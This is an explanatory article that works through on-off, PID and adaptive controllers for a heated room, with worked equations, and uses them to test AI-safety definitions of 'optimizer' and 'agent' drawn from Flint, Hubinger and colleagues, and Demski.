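# From on-off thermostats to model predictive control and reinforcement learning: which controllers count as optimizers or agents

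## Feedback control and the heated room used as an example

A controller is a device or program that acts on a physical process to bring a measured quantity to a wanted value and hold it there. A familiar example is the household thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off. Float valves regulated water clocks and kept wine vessels full in antiquity, and in about 1620 Cornelis Drebbel designed an incubator for hens' eggs with a self-regulating fire, according to the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini. Controllers now fly aircraft and run oil refineries. Some newer ones plan ahead with a simulation of the process, and others learn their behaviour by trial and error.

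AI safety researchers disagree about what the words "optimizer" and "agent" mean, and the thermostat is one of the disputed cases. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed. A room with a working thermostat fits that description. Whether it starts at 5 °C or 30 °C, it ends up near 20 °C, even if someone opens the door for a minute. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A thermostat doesn't search, so it is not an optimizer under this definition. In *Selection vs Control*, a reply to that definition, Demski objected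 that it excludes powerful controllers as well as trivial ones, and that things become "agent-like" at some point before they use explicit search.

Sources also disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook calls it one in the section *Agents Situated in Environments*. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places it below the minimum for agency because it compares the temperature with a setpoint but cannot appraise what matters. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some approaches in AI extend agency to thermostats, but prefers a definition that requires deliberation with a model.

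Several of these disputes depend on what happens inside a system, which is hard to find out for a large neural network but easy for most controllers. An engineer can list every number a thermostat stores and every step it performs. If two controllers hold the same room at the same temperature and a definition includes only one of them, the definition must depend on a difference in mechanism, which an engineer can look for. This comparison requires keeping the room the same while changing the controller. Building engineers already work this way. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of adding reinforcement learning to conventional heating control and finds that they all leave the physical loop unchanged and differ only in where the new algorithm intervenes.

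### The parts of the loop

The example is a single room with an electric heater. Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which here is the room. Franklin and his co-authors also count the heater as part of the plant, but the difference hardly matters for a heater that delivers its heat at once. The heater is the actuator, the device a controller uses to influence the plant. It has to be powerful enough for the coldest day, because no controller can get 5 kW out of a 4 kW heater.

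A thermometer on the wall is the sensor, and its reading is the measurement. This reading can differ from the temperature people care about. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a wall with the thermostat on its other side, and when dinner is baking on a cold day, he freezes in his study. The thermostat is working correctly, because it controls the temperature only where it is mounted.

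The setpoint is the value the controller should hold, in this case 20 °C. A disturbance is anything apart from the heater that changes the temperature, such as colder weather, an open window, sunlight or a room full of people. The control law is the rule that turns measurements into actions, for example "below 20 °C, heater on". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system with numerical rewards, the control law is called a policy.

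These parts form a closed loop when connected. The heater warms the room, the thermometer registers the change, and the new reading determines what the heater does next. Cutting the wire from the thermometer opens the loop, because the heater can still warm the room but no longer responds to its temperature.

### The room in numbers

One equation describes how the room warms and cools:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

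The equation is a heat balance. The left side is the rate at which heat builds up in the room. On the right, the first term is the heat entering through the walls, which is negative when it is colder outside than inside, and the second is the heat from the heater.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | indoor temperature | varies, in °C |
| t | time | in hours |
| dT/dt | rate at which the indoor temperature changes | varies, in °C per hour |
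| T_out | outdoor temperature | 0 °C |
| R | thermal resistance: the indoor–outdoor difference that drives 1 kW of heat through the walls | 10 °C per kW |
| C | thermal capacitance: the heat that warms the room by one degree | 1 kWh per °C |
| Q | heat from the heater | 0 to 4 kW |

At a steady temperature dT/dt is zero, so holding the room at 20 °C takes Q = (T − T_out)/R = (20 − 0)/10 = 2 kW, half of the heater's maximum power. At full power the room would eventually reach 40 °C, and with the heater off it would fall to 0 °C. At 20 °C the room loses 2 kW through the walls, so it cools at 2 °C per hour with the heater off and warms at the same rate with the heater at full power.

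These rates do not last, because the loss through the walls changes with the temperature. Suppose the heater stays at some constant power Q. The room is then heading for a final temperature T_end = T_out + RQ. Write D for the gap that remains, D = T − T_end. Substituting this into the room equation leaves

dD/dt = −D/(RC)

so the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, and the solution is D(t) = D(0) e^(−t/RC). The product RC is the time constant of the room: 10 °C per kW times 1 kWh per °C, which is 10 hours. After one time constant e^(−1), or about 37%, of the gap remains and the room has covered the other 63%. With the heater off, a room at 20 °C falls to 18.1 °C after one hour and to 7.4 °C after ten. With the heater full on, a room at 0 °C needs 6.9 hours to reach 20 °C.

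Digital controllers act at intervals, so they need the same result in steps. *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024), a field study in a real house, makes the conversion exactly, with a decay factor a = e^(−Δt/RC) for a time step Δt. For this room, with a step of one hour and 0 °C outdoors, a is 0.905 and the rule becomes

T_next = 0.905 T + 0.952 Q

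For a room at 20 °C with the heater at 2 kW, the predicted temperature an hour later is still 20 °C, apart from rounding. A controller that stores those two coefficients can make the same prediction for any heater setting.

The room's values are round numbers, but the equation is commonly used. In *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing*, Lee, Pergantis and Kircher (2026) fitted it to thermostat records from 74 American houses. They added a term for heat from people, appliances and the sun. The indoor–outdoor temperature difference explained about 90% of the variation in the heat supplied when averaged over whole nights, but 56% with hourly averages. Averaging over whole nights also cancels C out of the equation, so the result is good evidence for the R part of the model but little evidence about how fast a house warms up.

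For the speed of warming, *On the round-trip efficiency of an HVAC-based virtual battery* (2018) cites an argument that a model of this type is adequate for predictions up to a few days ahead. Schilt, Meister and Schuetz (2026) used a similar model in *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control*. They built a detailed simulation of a two-storey house, fitted the simple equation to three months of data from it, and gave the fitted equation to two controllers, which then heated the detailed house for six simulated days. Both kept the temperature within its limits. In that study, the detailed simulation was the plant and the simple equation was the controllers' internal model of it. In the example room, the plant and the internal model can coincide, but they are still separate. If the controller's copy of R were wrong, the room would still cool at the same rate.

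The equation leaves out some effects that make real rooms harder for a thermostat to control. Walls and furniture store heat, and a radiator full of hot water keeps warming the room after the boiler stops.

### Holding 20 °C without feedback

The simplest way to hold the room at 20 °C is to set the heater to 2 kW and leave it there. As long as it is 0 °C outside, this works from any starting temperature, because the gap D shrinks by itself. The room also recovers after someone opens the door. A cold room with a fixed heater therefore has a target that it reaches from a wide range of starting points, without a thermometer. This is awkward for a definition like Flint's, which would count the room as an optimizer. Physicists call such a resting point an attractor. *Defining optimization*, on the Dovetail research wiki, accepts that attractors count as optimizers and that the interesting ones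 need a further name.

The fixed heater fails when a disturbance lasts, because its output stays at 2 kW. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the room settles at 15 °C. A draughty window that halves R lowers it to 10 °C, and a few visitors who together give off 0.5 kW raise it to 25 °C.

Many water-based heating systems measure the outdoor temperature and adjust the heat to match. Schilt and colleagues describe the traditional arrangement, in which the controller uses the outdoor temperature alone. In the example room the rule would be Q = (20 − T_out)/10, which gives 2.5 kW at −5 °C and keeps the room at 20 °C. The loop is still open because nothing measures the room temperature, so the rule does not correct for the window or the visitors. It also depends on the 10 in the formula being right for the room.

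Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances that nobody has measured or foreseen. Franklin and his co-authors calculate this effect for a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. With a fixed throttle, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 miles per hour. When the controller instead sets the throttle in proportion to the speed error, with the gain they chose, the slope's effect shrinks by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 miles per hour. The controller needs only the speed error to do this, not a measurement of the slope.

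Feedback can also make matters worse if the correction is too strong or comes too late, as when a public-address system squeals because the microphone picks up sound from the loudspeakers. George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, ran into this problem around 1840 with a speed regulator for his telescopes, and reported that the machine "became perfectly wild".

### Five controllers and the questions to ask of them

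Engineers have closed the loop around rooms like this one in five main ways, which run roughly from simple to complex:

- An on-off thermostat switches the heater fully on below one temperature and fully off above another.
- A PID controller can set the heater anywhere between 0 and 4 kW, by adding three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error's accumulated sum and one to its rate of change.
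- An adaptive controller has a control law and also a second, slower process that changes the parameters of that law while the heating is running.
- A model predictive controller uses a model, such as the room equation, to find a good sequence of heater settings for the coming hours, applies the first setting, and then solves the problem again with a new measurement.
- A controller trained by reinforcement learning gets its policy from a training process that tries out actions and adjusts the policy towards those that earn more reward.

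Five questions bring out how they differ.

1. What does the controller store?
2. What does it predict?
3. What does it compare?
4. What changes in it with experience?
5. Where is its objective?

The first question has a definite answer for every controller, even a trained one. A reader may not be able to interpret a neural network's weights, but if the network's only input is the temperature of one room, an engineer can plot what the heater does at every temperature from 0 to 40 °C. Prediction matters because some definitions of agency require a model of the world, and a control law can respond sensibly to a cold room without containing one.

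A thermostat compares a measurement with a setpoint, which takes a single subtraction. A model predictive controller may compare many possible futures and keep the best. Only the second kind of comparison resembles the search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer.

Experience can change a controller's stored values, its setpoint, or its control law. A change in stored values is a weak sense of change, since any controller with a memory will hold different numbers at noon and at midnight. A change in the control law is a stronger one, and learning a setpoint falls in between. For example, Franklin and his co-authors mention thermostats with motion detectors that learn when people are at home and adjust the desired temperature to suit. The control law in such a thermostat can stay the same while the setpoint changes.

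The objective is the hardest of the five to locate. In Drebbel's incubator, the length of a rod set the target temperature. A vessel of alcohol and mercury pushed the rod up as it warmed, and the rod lowered a damper over the fire. A modern thermostat stores the setpoint as a number. Demski points out that a similar device could have many interacting sensors and actuators, with no single place that represents the target. Poole and Mackworth write of preferences "embedded in the thermostat", which the thermostat arguably does not know it has, and add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer.

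The heater fixed at 2 kW stores one number, which never changes, and it makes no predictions or comparisons. It contains neither the 20 °C target nor the resistance of the walls. The person who set the dial used both, dividing 20 by 10 to get the setting, so the objective and the model of the room were in that person's calculation.

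## On-off and PID controllers: correcting an error by a fixed rule

The simplest remedy for the fixed heater's failures is an on-off thermostat, in which a thermometer operates a switch. Engineers also call this two-position or bang-bang control.

With a single switching temperature, the heater would flick on and off each time the reading crossed 20 °C. Thermostats therefore have two switching temperatures, and the gap between them is the dead band. With a band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, the control law is:

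- at 19.5 °C or below, the heater is on at 4 kW;
- at 20.5 °C or above, the heater is off;
- between the two, the heater stays as it was.

Because of the last line, the thermostat needs a memory. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. This memory is a single bit, which a mechanical thermostat stores as the position of its switch.

The heater switches off when the room reaches 20.5 °C, and the room cools towards the outdoor temperature of 0 °C. Cooling to 19.5 °C takes RC ln(20.5/19.5), or 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 hours. The heater then switches on and warms the room towards 40 °C. Warming back to 20.5 °C also takes half an hour, because the gap between the room and 40 °C shrinks from 20.5 to 19.5 degrees. The room cycles about once an hour, and the heater delivers 2 kW on average.

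If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the same calculation gives 24 minutes off and 40 minutes on. The average output rises to 2.5 kW, which is what the room now needs. The outdoor-temperature rule also gave 2.5 kW, but only because its formula contained the thermal resistance of the walls. The thermostat produces this average without that number, because the room cools faster and warms more slowly in cold weather.

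A narrower band keeps the temperature steadier but makes the heater switch more often. A band of 0.2 °C would shorten the cycle to 12 minutes, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that frequent switching wears out equipment. The temperature also swings further than the band when there is a delay between the heater and the thermometer. In their simulation of a heated zone with a three-minute delay, a band of 1 °C produced a swing of about 1.7 °C. With a 15-minute delay, the example room would keep warming to about 21 °C after the heater turned off and keep cooling to about 19 °C after it turned on, which would double both the swing and the length of the cycle.

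### The heat anticipator

Many older thermostats reduce this swing with a heat anticipator, a small resistor that carries current while the heating is on and warms the thermostat's own sensor. The sensor reaches the upper switching temperature before the room does, so the burner stops early, and heat left in the system warms the room the rest of the way. Heating engineers called this "timed two-position action" in the *1960 Guide* (1960). *Anticipation and cycle rate*, in the trade magazine Contractor, explains that the resistor makes the thermostat "think" the room is warmer than it is. "Think" is a figure of speech here, since the switch responds to the sensor, which really is warmer.

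The anticipator does no calculation. *Low-Voltage Room Thermostat Performance* (National Bureau of Standards, 1983) compared tests of four commercial thermostats in a temperature-controlled chamber with computer simulations. Simulating a thermostat required four numbers besides the setpoint: how quickly its sensor responds, the gap between its switching temperatures, how quickly the anticipator warms up, and how much it finally warms the sensor. None of these describes the house, so a person has to match the anticipator to the heating system by choosing or adjusting the resistor.

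The same mechanism causes an error called droop, a shift in the switching temperature when the heating load changes. Suppose the anticipator would warm the sensor by 2 °C if it ran all the time. At 0 °C outdoors it runs half the time and adds 1 °C on average. At −5 °C it runs 62.5% of the time and adds 1.25 °C, so the room settles about a quarter of a degree cooler on the colder day.

### The three-term law and its origin in ship steering

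An on-off thermostat can get an average of 2 kW from a 4 kW heater only by running it half the time. If the heater's power is continuously adjustable, the controller needs a rule for choosing the power, usually the PID law. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in the refining, chemicals and paper industries, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

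The analysis behind the law comes from ship steering. Inventors had used the law's components in machines throughout the nineteenth century, but Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian-born engineer, published one of the first formal treatments in 1922. According to *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984), he argued that a good helmsman relies less on intuition than on "suitable timing based on actual observation", and that the right timing could therefore be calculated.

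Write α for the ship's deviation from its course and ρ for the rudder angle. Minorsky first considered rules that set ρ from α and its rates of change. These damp out a passing disturbance, but a steady wind leaves the ship off course by a constant angle. Minorsky then considered a rule that sets how fast the rudder moves:

dρ/dt = m α + n dα/dt + p d²α/dt²

Under this rule a steady wind causes no lasting deviation. Integrating both sides shows what it does to the rudder angle:

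ρ = m ∫α dt + n α + p dα/dt

This is the PID law, and m ∫α dt is its integral term. Minorsky omitted this term in the sea trials that followed on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923, so they did not test the PID law. The steering worked well with an added term for the ship's angular acceleration, but the navy removed the equipment because operating personnel strongly opposed automatic steering.

For the heated room, let e = 20 − T be the error, which is positive when the room is too cold. The law becomes

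Q = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d, called the gains, set how strongly the heater responds to each term. If the formula gives less than 0, the heater stays off, and if it gives more than 4 kW, the heater runs at 4 kW.

### The proportional term

Take K_p = 2 kW per °C and set the other two gains to zero. The heater then runs at full power below 18 °C and reduces its output steadily until it is off at 20 °C. To find where the room settles, set the heat supplied equal to the heat lost through the walls:

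2 (20 − T) = T/10

400 − 20T = T

T = 400/21 = 19.05 °C

The room settles 0.95 °C below the setpoint. It cannot settle at 20 °C, because the error there would be zero and the heater would supply no heat. The remaining error, called the offset, is 20/(1 + 10 K_p) for any gain K_p, so a gain of 10 kW per °C would reduce it to 0.2 °C.

High gain causes oscillation when the loop contains delays. In Åström and Murray's example with three lags in a row, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. Ziegler and Nichols (1942), in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*, describe on-off control as proportional control with infinite gain, which oscillates for the same reason.

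With early controllers, an operator corrected the offset by hand, adding a constant to the output, in this case 2 kW, so that the heater supplied the right amount of heat at zero error. This works only while conditions stay the same. At −5 °C outdoors, the room with the added 2 kW settles at 19.76 °C, and the operator has to adjust the constant again.

### The integral term

The integral term makes this adjustment automatically. It adds up the error over time, so it grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while the room is too warm. Åström and Murray prove, without using an equation for the room, that it removes the offset whenever the loop settles. If the heater's output and the error are both constant, the running sum must be constant too, which is possible only if the error is zero.

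Suppose K_i is 1 kW per °C-hour, where one °C-hour is an error of one degree lasting an hour. If the integral term starts from zero with the room at 19.05 °C, it initially grows at 0.95 kW per hour. As the room warms, the proportional term shrinks. The temperature settles at 20 °C, with the proportional term at zero, the integral term at 2 kW and the running sum of the error at 2 °C-hours.

If the outdoor temperature now drops suddenly to −5 °C, the room needs another 0.5 kW. It cools by about 0.18 °C during the next hour and then recovers. By the time it has recovered, the sum has grown by 0.5 °C-hours, exactly enough to supply the extra heat. The stored sum therefore reflects the room's heat loss, whether or not it counts as a model.

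The integral term grows while the room is too cold, whatever the cause, and this can lead to a fault called windup. Suppose someone cuts the power to the heater for eight hours overnight but leaves the controller running. The room falls to 9 °C while the controller keeps adding up the error, and by morning the integral term has reached about 52 kW, thirteen times what the heater can deliver. When the power returns, the room takes 4.4 hours to get back to 20 °C, and the integral term keeps growing during that time. The heater stays at full power until the room has been too warm for long enough to cancel the accumulated error, by which time the room has reached nearly 31 °C.

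Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a similar night shutdown, in which the room overshot by more than 6 °C. Disabling the controller while the heating was off kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C. So did subtracting from the running sum whenever the controller's output exceeded the heater's maximum power. The second remedy requires a description of the heater, but only its minimum and maximum power.

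### The derivative term

The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray combine it with the proportional term to show its effect:

K_p e + K_d de/dt = K_p (e + T_d de/dt), where T_d = K_d/K_p

The expression in brackets is what the error would be after a time T_d if it kept changing at its present rate. With K_p = 2 kW per °C and K_d = 0.5 kW per °C per hour, T_d is 15 minutes. If the room is at 19.5 °C and warming at 2 °C per hour, the extrapolated error is 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, so the two terms add up to no heat although the room is still half a degree too cold. In a system with delays, reducing the heat early prevents overshoot.

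This is a limited kind of prediction. At 19.5 °C, the room equation gives 20.0 °C after 15 minutes with the heater at full power and 19.0 °C with it off. The straight line gives 20.0 °C in both cases, because it depends only on the recent temperature and not on whether the heater will be on. Early sellers of derivative action called it "Pre-Act", and engineers of the time spoke of anticipatory control. Minorsky had already objected that such methods "do not actually anticipate" a disturbance. They respond to the motion it causes while that motion is still small.

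Many controllers omit the derivative term. One reason is that it amplifies measurement noise. Åström and Murray cite a survey of boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers had only proportional and integral terms, and they add that such a controller makes no prediction.

Åström and Murray consider temperature control a good use for the derivative term, because the sensors have little noise. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that field engineers rarely use it in buildings, where the heating responds slowly and another gain complicates the tuning. Their simulation suggests that omitting it has little effect on room temperature. After a 3 °C drop in outdoor temperature, the room strayed by at most 0.19 °C without the derivative term and 0.13 °C with it.

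In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström recall a remark from a 1989 conference on model predictive control that using a proportional-integral controller is like driving a car while looking only in the rear-view mirror, and that model predictive control would soon replace such controllers. The comparison describes the controller's inputs fairly, since the proportional and integral terms both come from errors that have already occurred. The forecast was wrong, as the survey of 11,000 controllers showed in 2002.

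### Tuning: the engineer as optimizer

The PID law leaves three gains to choose. Ziegler and Nichols worked for the Taylor Instrument Companies, which sold controllers with all three terms, and their 1942 paper gave engineers a quick way to choose the settings on site:

1. Turn off the integral and derivative terms.
2. Raise the proportional gain until the loop just keeps oscillating at a constant size. Call this gain K_u and the period of the oscillation P_u.
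3. Set the gains from the table.

| Terms in use | K_p | K_i | K_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.5 K_u | – | – |
| Proportional and integral | 0.45 K_u | 1.2 K_p/P_u | – |
| All three | 0.6 K_u | 2 K_p/P_u | K_p P_u/8 |

Without a delay, the room equation never oscillates under continuous proportional control, however high the gain. With a 15-minute delay, it oscillates at a gain of about 6.3 kW per °C, with a period of about one hour. The rule then sets the proportional gain to 3.2 kW per °C when the controller uses only the proportional term, and to 3.8 kW per °C when it uses all three terms.

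Ziegler and Nichols aimed for a response in which each swing is a quarter the size of the one before, which they described as "balancing the two evils" of offset and oscillation. On their test process, they adjusted the settings beyond what their formulas gave. They added a little derivative action, saw from the chart that the loop had become more stable, and nearly doubled the proportional gain. The temperature or pressure then returned too slowly after a disturbance, so they raised the integral setting as well. The final settings cut the largest deviation by 71% compared with the best settings they had found without derivative action.

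This procedure is a search in which the engineers tried settings, judged the results against a criterion and kept the best. The controller was only what they tested. The finished controller contained the chosen gains, but not the rejected ones or the criterion.

According to Åström and Murray, Ziegler and Nichols found their tuning formulas by tuning controllers by hand for a range of simulated processes and then looking for a pattern in the settings. Åström and Murray find the resulting settings too aggressive. The rules use too little information about the process, and a modest change in the process can upset the loop. Åström and Murray's own improved rules usually give lower gains.

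Many commercial controllers now carry out the test automatically. When someone presses a button, the controller switches to on-off control for a short time, which makes the process oscillate. It gets K_u and P_u from the size and period of the oscillation, uses them to calculate its gains, and returns to PID control. The gains then stay fixed until someone presses the button again.

### When on-off switching is optimal

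For some problems, on-off control is the best possible rule, even though it looks cruder than the PID law. Suppose the aim is to bring the room to 20 °C as fast as possible, with a heater that can supply anything from 0 to 4 kW. The solution comes from Pontryagin's principle, which the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956. It gives conditions that an optimal control must satisfy at every moment.

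With 0 °C outdoors, the method starts from an expression called the Hamiltonian:

H = 1 + λ (Q − T/R)/C

The 1 represents the passing time, and the fraction is the rate at which the room warms. The multiplier λ is how much one extra degree would change the remaining time. Under the principle, Q must be the permitted value that minimizes H.

H is linear in Q, so it is smallest at one end of Q's range. If the room is too cold, an extra degree shortens the remaining time, so λ is negative and the best Q is 4 kW. If the room is too warm, λ is positive and the best Q is 0. The method also gives dλ/dt = λ/(RC), so λ can grow in magnitude but never change sign. The heater therefore stays at one extreme until the room reaches 20 °C, and no other heating schedule gets it there sooner.

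The resulting rule is an on-off thermostat without a dead band. It is optimal only for reaching 20 °C, since the best way to stay there is a steady 2 kW. It would also stop being optimal if the aim included keeping electricity costs down.

The same argument applies to many other systems. Lehigh University's *State Space Control* sets it out for any linear plant with a bounded input. According to lecture notes from KTH, the Swedish technical university, the principle often leads to controls that use only the extreme values.

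A standard example is a cart that must stop at a target as soon as possible, with an acceleration of at most 1 m/s² in either direction. A handout from UTSA (2017) shows that the fastest way to do this is to accelerate fully and then brake fully, switching at most once. A cart at rest 4 metres from the target accelerates for two seconds, reaching the halfway point at 2 m/s, and then brakes for two seconds.

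A controller can do this without planning the journey. It calculates x + ½ v|v|, where x is the position relative to the target and v is the velocity, and pushes backwards when the result is positive and forwards when it is negative. The term ½ v|v| is the braking distance, signed by the direction of travel. The person who derived the formula used a model of the cart and compared the possible controls, but the controller only has to evaluate the formula and check the sign of the result.

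A room with a hot radiator resembles the cart, because the radiator's stored heat keeps warming the room after the heater shuts off, just as momentum keeps the cart moving. To reach a steady 20 °C in the shortest time, the heater would have to shut off early and let the stored heat warm the room the rest of the way. The heat anticipator shuts the heater off early in roughly this way, using a resistor instead of the formula.

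A neural network can also learn such a rule. *Is Pontryagin's Maximum Principle All You Need?* (2024) describes a network trained to satisfy Pontryagin's conditions without being shown any correct solutions. On a minimum-time problem, it arrived at the bang-bang control. The same switching rule can come from a proof, from training or from a manufacturer who wanted a cheap thermostat, so we can't tell from a rule's optimality whether the device applying it does any optimizing.

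### What the two controllers contain

The table answers the five questions for the thermostat and the PID controller.

| Question | On-off thermostat | PID controller |
|---|---|---|
| What does it store? | two switching temperatures and one bit | the setpoint, three gains, a running sum and the last error |
| What does it predict? | nothing | nothing, or a straight-line trend if it uses the derivative term |
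| What does it compare? | the reading with two limits | the reading with the setpoint |
| What changes in it with experience? | the bit | the running sum and the last error |
| Where is its objective? | in the switching temperatures | the target is in the setpoint; the trade-off between speed and stability is only in the engineer's choice of gains |

Neither controller compares alternative actions, because its rule gives only one heater setting for each combination of reading and memory. Neither calculates how the room temperature would change under a different setting, and the rule's parameters never change in normal operation.

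Fixed parameters become a problem when the plant changes. Suppose the delay in the example room grows from 15 to 30 minutes, perhaps because someone moves the thermometer further from the heater. The gain at which the loop keeps oscillating falls to about 3.2 kW per °C, almost exactly what the tuning rule recommended for proportional control with the original delay. The temperature will now swing for hours after every disturbance, and the controller will keep using the same gain until an engineer retunes it.

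## Adaptive control: changing the rule during operation

Adaptive control automates this retuning by adding a second feedback loop. The fast loop is an ordinary controller, such as the proportional law, and the slow loop changes that controller's parameters. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes the slow loop as feedback control of performance. This loop measures how well the fast loop is working, compares the result with a desired level and adjusts the controller to reduce the difference. For a room with a lengthening delay, the slow loop could measure how quickly the temperature swings die out and lower the gain if they die out too slowly.

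Engineers have never fully agreed on what counts as adaptive. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes a "profusion of definitions" in the late 1950s, and Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that a system is adaptive only relative to a stated set of conditions. Landau and colleagues exclude robust control, in which a fixed controller tolerates changes in the system. For instance, a fixed gain of 1.6 kW per °C would keep the example room stable with a delay of either 15 or 30 minutes, but it would leave an offset of 1.18 °C, compared with 0.61 °C at a gain of 3.2 kW per °C.

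An open window makes a simpler test than a delay, because it changes a number in the room equation. Suppose it halves R from 10 to 5 °C per kW, with 0 °C outdoors. The proportional controller with K_p = 2 kW per °C held the closed room at 19.05 °C. With the window open, the balance of heat becomes

2 (20 − T) = T/5

T = 200/11 = 18.18 °C

and the heater supplies 2 × 1.82 = 3.64 kW. To give a slow loop something to adjust, add a term to the control law:

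Q = 2 (20 − T) + θ (20 − T_out)

The best value of θ is 1/R, because the new term then supplies exactly the heat that the room loses at 20 °C. This value is 0.1 kW per °C with the window closed and 0.2 with it open. The plain proportional controller has θ = 0. Gain scheduling, model-reference adaptive control and self-tuning regulators are different ways of setting θ.

### Gain scheduling

A gain-scheduled controller gets its parameters from a table. In the example room, a switch on the window frame would select θ = 0.1 when the window is closed and θ = 0.2 when it is open. An engineer works out both values beforehand.

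Autopilots on commercial jets adjust their parameters this way, based on speed and altitude. Landau and colleagues also describe a French production line that coats steel strip with zinc. A gauge can measure the coating only after the strip has cooled, so the delay in the loop depends on how fast the strip is moving. The controller adjusts its sampling interval to match the strip's speed.

The controller corrects immediately but never checks whether the correction worked. If a strong wind lowers R to 3, the table still supplies 0.2 and the room stays too cold. Landau and colleagues therefore call gain scheduling open-loop adaptation and do not consider it fully adaptive under their definition. One could equally describe the controller and its table as a fixed control law with one more input, the position of the window.

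### Model-reference adaptive control and the MIT rule

Model-reference adaptive control starts from a reference model, which describes the response the engineer wants. For the room, it might specify that after a setpoint change the remaining gap shrinks with a time constant of one hour. If someone raises the setpoint from 18 to 20 °C, the reference model gives 19.26 °C after one hour and 19.73 °C after two. The slow loop compares these values with the thermometer readings and adjusts the controller until the room follows the same curve.

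Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way of making the adjustment in 1958. Write T_m for the output of the reference model and e for the tracking error T − T_m. (In the PID law, e stood for 20 − T.) The MIT rule changes θ so as to reduce ½e²:

dθ/dt = −k e ∂e/∂θ

This is gradient descent. The derivative ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change if θ were slightly larger, and the positive constant k sets the speed of adjustment.

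Suppose the setpoint has been 20 °C for a long time, so that T_m is also 20 °C, and θ is 0.1 when someone opens the window. The room settles at

T = (40 + 20θ)/(2 + 1/R) = 42/2.2 = 19.09 °C

so e is −0.91 °C. The derivative is 20/(2 + 1/R), which depends on the unknown R but is positive whatever R is. The designer can therefore replace it with a positive constant. θ rises until the error disappears, which happens at θ = 0.2, with the heater at 4 kW. The controller has found the right setting without calculating R.

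While the setpoint and the outdoor temperature stay constant, the adaptive term is equivalent to the integral term of the PID law, since θ accumulates the error. The two terms differ when either temperature changes. If someone lowers the setpoint to 18 °C, the adaptive term drops at once to 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 kW, which is correct for the new temperature. An integral term would stay at 4 kW until new errors had reduced it.

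The MIT rule can make the loop unstable, especially when there is a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers in the 1960s began to derive adjustment rules from stability proofs instead, using a method named after Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer defines a quantity that combines the squared tracking error with the squared distance of the parameters from their ideal values, then chooses an adjustment rule that never lets this quantity increase. Both errors then stay bounded, and the designer can go on to prove that the tracking error shrinks to zero.

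Adjusting the parameters helps only if some parameter value would work. With the window open and the room at 18 °C, full power warms it by only 0.4 °C per hour, while the reference model requires 2 °C per hour. Landau and colleagues' fundamental hypothesis is that suitable values exist for every condition the plant may be in.

### The self-tuning regulator

A self-tuning regulator first estimates the plant and then calculates its control law from the estimate. Suppose it takes over from the plain proportional controller in the room with the open window. The temperature is 18.18 °C and the heater is supplying 3.64 kW, so

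R = 18.18/3.64 = 5 °C per kW

Holding 20 °C therefore takes 20/5 = 4 kW, the heater's limit. The regulator sets θ to 1/5, and the room slowly warms back to 20 °C. If it were any colder outdoors, no controller could hold 20 °C with this heater.

A single pair of readings may be wrong, so practical estimators move only part of the way each time. Landau and colleagues give the general form:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × measurement × prediction error

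Suppose the estimate of 1/R is still 0.1 when the readings above arrive. The predicted heater power needed to hold 18.18 °C is then 1.82 kW, half the actual figure. With a gain that removes half the prediction error at each step, the estimate goes from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, and approaches 0.2. Small steps average out noise but delay the correction. When someone closes the window again, the room drifts up towards 20.95 °C until the estimate catches up.

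The regulator acts as if its current estimate were exactly true, a principle called certainty equivalence. Suppose the window is actually closed, and the extra heat loss comes from an air conditioner removing a constant 1.82 kW. The readings would again be 18.18 °C and 3.64 kW. A regulator whose model has no term for the air conditioner would count the loss as heat escaping through the walls. It would still settle at 20 °C, with the heater at 3.82 kW, but it would estimate R as 5.24 when the true value is 10. The mistake would matter when the weather changed. At 10 °C outdoors, the estimate gives a heater power of 1.91 kW, but the room needs 2.82 kW.

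Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that in adaptive control generally, a controller can track its target well without its parameter estimates ever reaching the true values. The estimates are sure to converge only if the signals in the loop keep varying enough, a condition called persistent excitation.

The reference model describes the wanted behaviour, while the self-tuner's estimate is a model of the plant. Opening the window should change the estimate of R but not the reference model. The slow loop changes the controller when the temperature differs from the reference model's output, and changes the estimate when the temperature differs from the estimate's prediction. Landau and colleagues point out that the same adjustment algorithm can do both. In a self-tuner, the real plant takes the place of the reference model, and the algorithm adjusts a predictor to match the plant.

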